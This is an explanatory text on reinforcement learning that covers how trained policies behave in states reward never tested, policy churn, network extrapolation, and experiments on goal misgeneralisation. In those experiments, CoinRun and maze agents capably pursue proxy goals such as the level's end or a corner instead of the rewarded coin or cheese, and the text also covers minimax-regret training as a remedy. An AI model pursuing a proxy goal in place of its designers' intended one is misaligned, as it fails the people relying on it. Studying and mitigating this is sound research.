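Several common techniques influence behaviour in states that the current policy never enters. Some use real rewards from those states, others use predicted rewards, and the rest act independently of reward.

Replaying old data is selection by reward, because the replayed rewards came from real visits. A deep Q-network's buffer may still hold states that its current policy avoids, so how often each state appears in the buffer matters more than d(s). Watkins and Dayan note that heavy reuse of old data biases learning towards that particular sample. In the limit, the agent learns the best actions for the transitions and rewards it happened to observe, which may differ from the best actions for the real environment.

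The training data can also come from another agent. A state then counts as visited if it occurs anywhere in the data, even if the learning agent was never there. This is less reliable than learning from its own experience. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a copy of a skilled agent continued to train on data from the fixed original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, apparently because it could not try out its own mistakes and have them corrected.

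Q-learning can select behaviour by a learned estimate of reward, because its update uses the highest value estimate among all actions in the next state, including actions the agent has never taken. If one of these untried actions has a high estimate, the agent learns to head towards the state where it is available. In a table, that estimate is the initial value the programmer set, while in a network it is generalised from other experience. An agent that is still exploring can try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from stored data cannot.

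Estimates based on very little data can be almost as misleading. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain many trials of the better action and only one of the worse. A learner that picks the action with the higher observed average will choose the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however many trials there are of the better one. The usual remedy, called pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each action's observed average, and the penalty grows as the number of trials falls. At a 95% confidence level, their formula subtracts about 3.2 for an action with one trial and 0.03 for one with 10,000. An action with no trials gets an infinite penalty. The penalty depends only on the counts, so it discourages an untried action even if it would have earned the most.

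Training in imagined states also relies on a learned estimate. As Chen and colleagues explain, model-based methods first estimate how the environment works, then look for a good policy as if the estimate were accurate. The d(s) in the policy gradient becomes the frequency of state s in the model's imagined episodes. If the model predicts that the door sometimes opens, the side room can have a positive d(s), and training will adjust what the agent does there. But if the model also wrongly predicts solid floor where the pit is, training may make the agent more likely to fall in. An exact simulator has the real rewards and transitions, so any state the agent enters there has been part of its training.

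Entropy bonuses reward the agent for keeping its choices random. Programs usually calculate the bonus in sampled states, so for a table it has no direct effect on unvisited ones. It can have an indirect effect by making the agent explore more, after which real rewards can select its behaviour in the new states. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a related penalty that applies equally in every state, visited or not. It adds a second term to the derivative:

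d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ) + (λ / S) · (1 / M − π(a | s))

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, S the number of states and M the number of actions. Where d(s) is zero, only the second term remains, and it pushes the probability of every action towards 1/M, regardless of reward. In the side room, the agent would end up going right half the time, whether or not there is a pit. Entropy does not remove the need for visits in theory either. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) studies policy gradients with an entropy bonus and still assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the start.

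Weight decay, another pressure unrelated to reward, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, including weights that no reward has ever affected. The second corridor agent has a weight of −8 that makes it go right only 2% of the time in the side room. If weight decay removes 0.1% of that weight per update, the weight will be about −0.05 after 5,000 updates. As long as reward keeps the corridor weight near 4, the agent will then go right 98% of the time there. If there were a pit on the right, an agent that almost always avoided it would now almost always fall in, with no change in its reward.

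Training may also penalise a policy for departing from a reference policy, which is often the policy as it was before the current round of training. A penalty calculated only in sampled states has no effect on a table's entries for other states. In a network, it can still limit how far the shared weights move, and so may keep behaviour in other states closer to the reference. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a penalty that covers every state, with a reference policy that chooses all actions equally often.

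The penalty does not depend on reward, but earlier rewards may have shaped the reference policy. Suppose an agent first trains with the side-room door open and learns to avoid the pit, then trains again with the door shut. A penalty that covered every state would help preserve what it had learned. Reward selected that behaviour during the earlier round of training, when the agent could still visit the room.

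## What decides the behaviour, if reward does not?

In states where reward had no influence on a trained policy, its behaviour depends on the parameters it started with, how its architecture links one state to another, and which states it visited during training. These causes are hard to separate in a large neural network, but Razin and colleagues worked out their effects exactly for a simple family of control problems.

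### Linear control

In a linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, the state x is a list of D numbers that the controller should bring to zero. At each step the controller picks a control u, and the next state is

x′ = A·x + B·u

The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes the effect of the control. The controller is also linear, with u = K·x. Training adjusts the matrix K to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of an episode's states, from the starting state to the state H steps later. Minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising a reward. Razin and colleagues did not penalise use of the control, and they made it strong enough to send any state to zero in one step.

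Under the controller K, each state x becomes (A + B·K)·x. K cannot change the cost of the starting state, so the total cost is lowest when (A + B·K)·x₀ = 0 for every training start x₀. This condition restricts K only in the directions that the training starts span. For example, with two dimensions and the single start (1, 0), it fixes the first column of K, but the second column can contain any two numbers. Infinitely many controllers therefore reach the minimal training cost.

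Training starts from K = 0, which means no control, and follows the policy gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that if a direction x is perpendicular to every state encountered in training, K·x stays at zero. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of states from the current episodes, so its product with x is zero and no update can change the control in that direction. If K started as some other matrix, the control in that direction would keep the value that matrix gave it, just as the second weight of the corridor agent kept its initial value.

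The states encountered in training include those that came up only in early episodes. An optimal controller sends each initial training state straight to zero, but an untrained one applies no control, so the state evolves under A alone. Updates from those early episodes can improve control in directions that the final controller never visits.

To measure this effect, Razin and colleagues took directions perpendicular to all the training starts and calculated the average squared length of the state one step later. An error of zero would be perfect. Their baseline is a controller that handles the training starts perfectly but applies no control in the perpendicular directions. They then analysed a system that shifts each coordinate one place along in a cycle, so that an uncontrolled episode visits all D directions in turn. If H is a multiple of D and the step size is suitable, the trained controller's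 error, as a fraction of the baseline error, is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

With five dimensions, the bound is 64% for episodes of 5 steps and 2.6% for episodes of 45 steps.

### A two-dimensional example

Let D = H = 2, and let B be the identity matrix, so that the next state is A·x plus the control. Training always starts from e₁ = (1, 0), and the perpendicular direction is e₂ = (0, 1). The matrix M = A + K turns each state into the next.

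Suppose that the system swaps e₁ and e₂. Without control, the first episode goes from e₁ to e₂ and back to e₁. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The cost is 1 + |M·e₁|² + |M²·e₁|². Its gradient at M = A has an entry of 4 for the part of M that sends e₁ to e₂, and an entry of 2 for the part that sends e₂ to e₁. The other two entries are zero.
2. A step of size 1/4 reduces the first of these parts from 1 to 0 and the other from 1 to 1/2.
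3. The new controller sends e₁ to zero, so the training cost is minimal, the gradient is zero and training stops.
4. The same controller sends e₂ to (1/2, 0), which has a squared length of 1/4. The baseline controller would send e₂ to e₁, which has a squared length of 1.

The error is therefore 1/4 of the baseline, exactly the value of the bound.

Now suppose the system, without control, leaves every state where it is. An episode that starts at e₁ can only reach multiples of e₁, so it never visits e₂. With the same step size, the controlled system multiplies e₁ by −0.5 after one update, by −0.125 after two, and then by numbers ever closer to zero. The cost approaches its minimum, but the control at e₂ never changes.

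| System | Initial control at e₂ | Where the trained controller sends e₂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps e₁ and e₂ | None | (1/2, 0) | 1/4 |
| Leaves states in place | None | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Leaves states in place | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Leaves states in place | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 |

The last three controllers differ only in their initial settings and have identical costs at every stage of training, yet one is perfect at e₂ and another doubles the state at every step.

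Razin and colleagues call e₂ unseen in both systems because no training episode starts there. But in the swapping system, the agent visited e₂ in its first episode, and its control there affected the cost. That makes e₂ an off-policy state, and reward selected the change in control. In the system that leaves states in place, e₂ is an unvisited state, and nothing selected the control there.

A linear controller's action at a sum of states must also be the sum of its actions at each state. The state (1, 1) never comes up in the system that leaves states in place. If K starts at zero, a controller trained at e₁ removes the e₁ part of this state and leaves the e₂ part alone, so (1, 1) becomes (0, 1).

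In supervised learning, when many linear predictors fit the training data equally well, gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared entries. That rule would give the wrong answer in the swapping system. Among controllers with minimal training cost, the baseline always has the smallest norm. In the example, its squared norm is 1, while the trained controller's is 1.25 because it kept the useful control it learned at e₂. Razin and colleagues leave open whether policy gradient minimises some other measure of complexity.

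### Random systems and neural controllers

The cyclic system encourages exploration by design. For a more typical case, Razin and colleagues filled A with random numbers and proved that a single update reduces the expected error below the baseline. The guarantee is weak because it requires a tiny step size. With five dimensions and five steps, it ensures a reduction of at most about one part in 65 billion. In experiments of that size, training reduced the error substantially in both random and cyclic systems, but not at all in systems that leave states in place. The random systems often improved less than the cyclic ones, which the theory does not explain.

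They also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum upright and to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target position. A network with random initial weights applies almost no control, so the pendulum and quadcopter fell below their starting positions during the first episodes. After training, the controllers performed almost perfectly from starting positions lower than any used in training.

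The training objective did not require this success. When the researchers changed the objective to reward bad behaviour from the new starts, the resulting controllers still did well from the training starts but failed from the new ones. The trained quadcopter controller also succeeded from some starts to the side of the training starts, though its success varied with distance. Falling does not obviously take a quadcopter sideways, so the way the network generalises probably contributed too.

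### How training in one state changes another

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for how an update in one state spreads to others. Let f(s) be the network's output in state s, and let ∇f(s) list how strongly that output responds to each parameter. After a small update based on state s, the output in another state s̄ changes by about

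∇f(s̄) · ∇f(s) · δ

where δ depends on the learning rate and on what the agent learned in s. Nothing in the formula depends on the rewards available in s̄.

For the corridor agent, ∇f(s) is the list of features. The dot product of the side room's features (1, 1) and the corridor's (1, 0) is 1, the same as that of the corridor's features with themselves, so each update in the corridor shifts both scores by the same amount. In a table, the gradients for different states have a dot product of zero, so an update in one state does not affect the others. For a linear controller, the dot product of the gradients equals the dot product of the two states, so perpendicular states do not affect each other. In a deep network, ∇f(s) depends on the current parameters, so the effect of an update in one state on the score in another changes during training.

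These links can be strong. Schaul and colleagues found that each update changes the preferred action in about 9% of states in DoubleDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, and about 6% in R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They call these rapid changes policy churn. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 transitions from a buffer of a million, so most of the affected states cannot have been in the batch. Over a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

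Schaul and colleagues looked for the cause of churn by changing one part of the training at a time. Fixing the data or replacing the agent's own moving targets with observed returns made little difference. Of these changes, only restricting learning to a linear function greatly reduced churn. They concluded that the likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

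Much of the churn in preferred actions is harmless. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after performance had levelled off. In a small game of catching a falling ball, late changes occurred mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference.

Schaul and colleagues measured churn in states from the replay buffer, all of which the agent had visited. Their figures show that these states are linked, but do not measure behaviour in unvisited ones. Training cannot correct harmful changes in unvisited states, so the agent's behaviour there may depend on exactly when training stopped, though these experiments did not test that.

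Tang and Berseth found that churn also affects methods that train a policy directly. Changes in the predicted values alter the next policy update, the changed policy then alters the next value update, and the errors can build up. They reduced churn by penalising changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of recorded data, which often improved learning.

### The tandem effect

If reward and data determined what a network learns, two networks with the same architecture should learn much the same policy from the same experience. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tested this with pairs of deep Q-networks. In each pair, an active agent played the game and a passive agent learned from the active agent's experience. Both trained on identical batches in the same order but started with different random weights.

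The passive agents generally failed to learn well, even though the same data was enough for the active agents. This is known as the tandem effect. Across 57 Atari games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the active agent's states after 100 million steps. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions, which rarely occurred in the data. If the passive agent overestimated the value of one of these rare actions, it could not correct the mistake by trying the action itself.

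Starting from the same weights did not solve the problem. In this study's experiments, mentioned earlier, a copy of a skilled agent trained on data from the fixed original, and its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The same thing happened when the copy learned only to predict observed returns, so errors from learning on its own predictions cannot be the main cause, although they do make overestimates worse.

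Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the effect to a combination of missing data and the way networks generalise, and several results support them:

- **Own experience:** when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50% it disappeared.
- **Shared layers:** when the passive agent used the active agent's layers and trained only its own final linear layer, it performed as well as the active agent.
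- **Network shape:** in simple control tasks, wider networks had smaller gaps and deeper networks had larger ones.
- **More training:** extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.

The tandem effect mainly concerns actions that are rare in the data, many of them in familiar states. Such an action may take the passive agent into states that the active agent seldom or never visited. The experiments show that reward, data and architecture together can leave much of a policy's behaviour undetermined, even in states that occur in the data.

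### Far from the training data

Networks do not generalise arbitrarily, however. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The output of such a network consists of linear pieces, so it must eventually become a straight line along any direction from the origin. The paper found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation. For example, a network trained on part of a parabola soon continues it as a straight line.

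They also proved that a two-layer network's predictions approach a straight line, under the idealised assumption that the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. The difference between the local slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

A network that extrapolates in a straight line can still get the slope wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, the errors outside the training range were much larger. The corridor agent has this problem because its second feature is always zero in training. Some directions are also missing when two features, such as a goal's colour and shape, always occur together.

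The linear pattern has several known limits:

- **Other activation functions:** Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, note that the theorem covers only ReLU networks. They tested a network of GELUs, a smooth alternative. A single GELU grows without limit on one side and flattens to zero on the other, but the output of the whole network grew without limit on both sides.
- **Inputs near the origin:** Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that the idealised ReLU network extrapolates quadratically close to the origin when that region lies outside the training data.
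- **Layer normalisation:** this common operation rescales the signals inside a network. Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer of it keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data.

Linear extrapolation tends to make a policy extremely confident in states it never visited, even though no reward has tested its choices there. Suppose the scores of two actions differ by 0.5 + 0.3t at distance t along some direction. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability of 62% for the preferred action at t = 0, 97% at t = 10 and 99.8% at t = 20.

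### Falling back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended towards a constant, often close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For a classifier, that is the overall frequency of each label in the training data. The pattern held across eight datasets and several kinds of network, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a network.

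Kang and colleagues propose a two-part explanation. The weights of a trained network respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's bias terms, constants that it adds at each layer regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the combined effect of these constants was close to the best constant prediction.

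This may be compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, because inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so scaling up a familiar input produces a stronger signal, while an input of ordinary size with an unfamiliar pattern can produce a weaker one. The same network could therefore extrapolate linearly in the first case and fall back on a constant in the second.

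What a policy falls back on in unfamiliar states depends on what its network learned to predict. Kang and colleagues gave two kinds of agent a choice between naming the object in a picture and abstaining. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, -4 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining. One agent predicted the reward of each option and picked the option with the highest prediction. The other was an ordinary classifier trained to predict the correct label.

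With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the pictures became less familiar, the reward predictor's predictions moved towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. The classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two agents earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the pictures became less familiar.

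The first agent's caution was extrapolation that training had not selected for, although the average rewards in training determined the values it defaulted to. Changing the training objective was enough to produce behaviour different from the classifier's.

If the same pattern held for a policy that learns to classify states by the action a demonstrator took, and 90% of the demonstrated actions were "go straight", the policy would tend to go straight about 90% of the time in very unfamiliar states. Kang and colleagues did not test this, and left imitation learning, Q-learning and policy gradients to future work.

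### Tests in reinforcement learning

The clearest example of linear extrapolation in reinforcement learning involves unfamiliar actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examines agents that learn from stored data to predict the value of continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint. The actions in the data averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest predicted values were almost always at the edge of the permitted range.

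Linear extrapolation explains why the predicted value is highest at the edge of the range. If the value is still rising where the data end and continues in a straight line, it keeps rising until it reaches the edge. Adding layer normalisation did not remove the problem. This is compatible with Ziomek and Whittle's proof, because a bounded function can still rise all the way to the edge.

Results in unfamiliar states have been less uniform. In *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained policies to decide when to hold vehicles in a simulated 12-line transit network. They used normal passenger demand for training and up to 50 times as much for testing. They compared several designs for the part of the neural network that chooses actions, including a linear arithmetic unit, flexible curves called splines,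 and ordinary ReLU and tanh layers.

The arithmetic unit did best when demand was constantly five times the normal level, but other designs did better in several of the remaining conditions. Most of the improvement over an earlier method came from a set of changes, shared by all the new designs, that made training more stable. These changes therefore mattered more in these tests than the design of the final layers.

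Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a smooth policy can depart from a straight-line continuation of its behaviour. At distance d from a training state, the difference is at most L·d²/2, where L measures how quickly the policy's slope can change. If L is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 at a distance of 2 and 5 at a distance of 10. Predictions based on the policy's local slope are therefore reliable near the training state but can soon become useless farther away. Even an accurate prediction would not show that the action is good.

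Designers can also choose the fallback. *XQCfD* (2026) describes agents that first imitate demonstrations and then continue with reinforcement learning. In states that the demonstrations did not cover, an ordinary network may strongly prefer some arbitrary action, which interferes with exploration. The proposed policy uses features that make it revert to preferring all actions equally when it is far from the demonstrations. It explores those states at random, so the agent can collect rewards there and reinforcement learning can begin to select a behaviour.

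## What did agents do when the coin or the cheese was moved?

In the Amidar study, agents in unfamiliar states mostly stood still or died, but an agent can also stay competent in such states and head for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental examples of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In what they call goal misgeneralisation, an agent in new conditions still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded, so it earns little reward. Each of their experiments involved a proxy goal, an aim that goes with the rewarded one throughout training but may not do so elsewhere.

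Researchers define goal misgeneralization differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path look more like that of a goal-directed policy than an undirected one. They also require low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define how low. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that it could do the task well after a little extra training. Otherwise they call the result a capability failure. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

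### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end, and touching it ended the episode. During training, agents therefore could not reach a state where they had already passed the coin, where the coin was in the middle of a level, or where the end wall had no coin beside it. An agent that sought the coin and an agent that sought the right-hand end could have behaved identically throughout training and earned the same reward.

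The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. This rules out both a general loss of skill and reliable pursuit of the coin. The agents could still have been slightly attracted to the coin, even though heading right would often make them run into it by accident.

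To estimate how often an agent collects the coin by accident, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often it would do so if the coin were invisible. Their trained agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so they did not ignore it completely. They may have been weakly attracted to the coin, or seeing it may have changed their movements in some less purposeful way.

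Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and agents that had a memory. The agents' reward, averaged over ten training runs, was almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agents were collecting coins by chance on their way to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline in *CoinRun*, a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It collected 55.50% of randomly placed coins, while their trained agent collected 59.13% over 50,000 levels. They suggest that the trained agent may have collected more only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. Comparing the same agent with visible and invisible coins is a better test, because its other skills stay the same. But Armstrong and colleagues also describe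 an episode in which the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

They then tested whether the original training data could be used to teach the agent the intended goal. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared rewarded and unrewarded images from training with unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels. It produced two candidate reward functions that fit the training rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at an example image for each. After 100,000 further steps of training on the coin function, without any actual reward from the new levels, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins.

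### A wall the agent could walk through

An agent that went to the right-hand end might have been heading for the wall, where it had always found the coin, or it might just have been moving right. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues used an end wall that the agent could pass through.

Their agents each had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and helped to train the actor. The researchers first compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the critic predicted the most reward when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although it would have stopped there or gone back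 after passing through if the actor had followed the critic's predictions.

The actor and critic had learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their network. One likely reason is that they needed different information in training. A good prediction of reward depends on how close the end of the level is, because a distant reward is discounted more and the agent might die before reaching it. The actor could do well by moving right and avoiding obstacles, without detecting where the level ended. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes more generally that the features needed to choose good actions are not enough to predict value accurately. In its experiments, agents trained on more levels generalised better but predicted value less accurately.

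The result with the permeable wall is strong evidence that the actor was not heading for the wall. It doesn't show whether the actor was trying to get as far right as possible or had merely acquired a habit of moving right. The two would lead to different behaviour in a level where the only route to the far right first goes left.

### Cheese in a maze

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

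Each maze has exactly one route between any two points, and that route often leads away from the corner for part of the way. An agent with a fixed preference for moving up and right would get stuck in dead ends, so this agent must have been responding to the layout. The test also distinguishes going to the corner from going to the cheese. But it doesn't distinguish "go to the corner" from "get as far up and right as the maze allows", because both lead to the same square.

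A second maze experiment removed position as a clue by putting the training reward, a yellow diagonal line, in a random place. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there.

This agent's behaviour fits "go to the yellow thing" much better than "go to the line". But it may have responded to one component of the colour signal rather than to a general concept of yellow. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* later found that agents in a simplified version of the maze relied on particular colour channels, and that changing only the random seed could change their preference.

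It is also debatable whether the agent made a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether its designers wanted it to collect yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

### Keys and chests

In the last of these experiments, the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had the reverse.

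In the test, the agent took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The detour brought no reward and delayed the final one. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a delay of 50 steps reduces the present value of a reward by about 5%.

No training state contained more keys than unopened chests, so every key could open a chest. Training therefore never distinguished collecting keys to open chests from collecting them for their own sake. The test counts against the idea that the agent collected only as many keys as it needed. But the agent could still have been following a rule such as "collect every key, then open the chests", which gives keys priority without treating them as the final goal.

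The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures and left the remaining chests unopened. This suggests that it was sometimes responding to the appearance of a key, whether or not it could collect or use one.

### Changing where the reward appears in training

Langosco and colleagues also changed the training, by placing the coin in random positions in some of the CoinRun levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

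This is evidence that the original training had not selected going right over seeking the coin. If the original agents had gone right because it earned substantially more reward, a small change in the levels should not have reversed the outcome. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 55.5% of the altered levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' simple program did, it misses the coin in the other 44.5%. Only 2% of the levels were altered, so this lowers its average reward by 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9% of the maximum. A penalty of roughly this size was enough to make coin-seeking much more common.

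The estimate is rough because training adjusts a policy gradually rather than choosing between two finished policies by comparing their averages. An easily learned habit of moving right can therefore become established early. Reward reinforced moving right over standing still or moving left, but an agent that sought the coin would also have moved right in those levels, so this reward did not favour either description. The experiment also shows that the network and training method could learn to seek the coin when some rewards depended on it.

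Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. No reward had ever depended on how they responded to a coin in the left-hand 80%, so training had not selected their behaviour there either. This time, though, the behaviour matched what the designers wanted.

A similar change helped less in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right-hand corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent did better with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. However, an agent could still do well in training by going to the region and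 then looking for the cheese, a strategy that would fail only if the cheese was outside the region.

### Average reward and worst regret

Adding a few random coins works if the designer knows which clue might mislead the agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that does not require this knowledge. They treat each possible layout of a game as a level θ, and write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in that level. The policy's regret is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible:

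G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner does not distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than C under the true goal. A fraction α of the levels are distinguishing in training, and a larger fraction β are distinguishing after deployment.

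Standard training tries to maximise average return, but it may stop at a policy slightly short of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training could produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC of the true return. The proof constructs such a policy:

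1. In every distinguishing level, choose behaviour that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C under the true goal. The definition guarantees that such behaviour exists.
2. In the other levels, choose any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy. It is also optimal for the true goal, so it loses nothing.
3. The policy loses at most 1 in a fraction α of the training levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.
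4. After deployment it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

If α is zero, the theorem applies even when ε is zero, so perfect optimisation does not rule out the bad policy. When distinguishing levels are rare but present, perfect optimisation would rule it out, but the gain from doing so may be too small for actual training to detect. The theorem shows only that goal misgeneralisation is possible. Whether it happens depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem does not model.

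Minimax regret training is meant to minimize a policy's largest regret in any level. In principle, an adversary finds the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. In one example, 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing. One policy seeks the cheese but is slightly slow, while the other takes the shortest route to the corner.

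| Policy | Regret in non-distinguishing levels | Regret in distinguishing levels | Average regret in training | Average regret after deployment | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese, but slowly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Goes straight to the corner | 0 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

The policy that goes to the corner has a higher average return in training than the policy that seeks the cheese, because a small improvement in 99% of levels outweighs a large failure in 1%. If policies are instead judged by their worst regret, the cheese-seeking policy does better, however rare the levels where the two policies behave differently.

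Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a policy's worst regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return after deployment is within ε of the best. In their main setting, the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level and the lowest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. If the adversary finds the worst levels only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its error.

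The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot see everything about the level. If two levels look identical but require opposite moves, no policy can have zero regret in both. When an agent's worst regret comes from such a pair, minimising the worst regret gives it no incentive to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere. If the lowest possible worst regret is 0.3, the agent's regret after deployment could be as high as 0.3 + ε, even in levels where zero regret was possible.

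Using worst return instead of worst regret would not work. An adversary that looks for low returns can choose mazes where the cheese is walled off and every policy earns nothing. These mazes have zero regret, because the best possible return is also zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used worst return, about 80% of the levels the adversary kept were unsolvable in most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents performed badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

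These theorems are compatible with the argument that reward cannot select behaviour in states training never samples. Minimax regret training prevents the failure by making distinguishing levels part of training. This assumes that the adversary can put the agent in those levels and that the reward there reflects the true goal. The guarantee also concerns returns from each level's starting position. In a maze where the mouse can start on any open square, this covers almost every situation, but in a game with a fixed start it does not cover states the policy never reaches.

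### How well minimax regret worked in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds, each 13 squares wide and 13 high:

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese was in the top left-hand corner in non-distinguishing levels and in a random place in the others.
- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese and a dish were together in non-distinguishing levels and usually apart in the others. Only the cheese earned a reward, and touching the dish alone ended the episode.
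- **Keys and chests:** non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. This division was approximate, because the best order for collecting the objects depends on the layout.

The experiments varied the fraction of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also included runs where none or all of the levels were distinguishing. The agents were then tested on distinguishing levels. Standard training drew new levels at random from a fixed mixture. One regret-based method, prioritised level replay, kept a store of 4,096 levels and replayed those with the highest estimated regret. Another, ACCEL, also made small changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could produce new variants of a distinguishing level but could not make a non-distinguishing level distinguishing.

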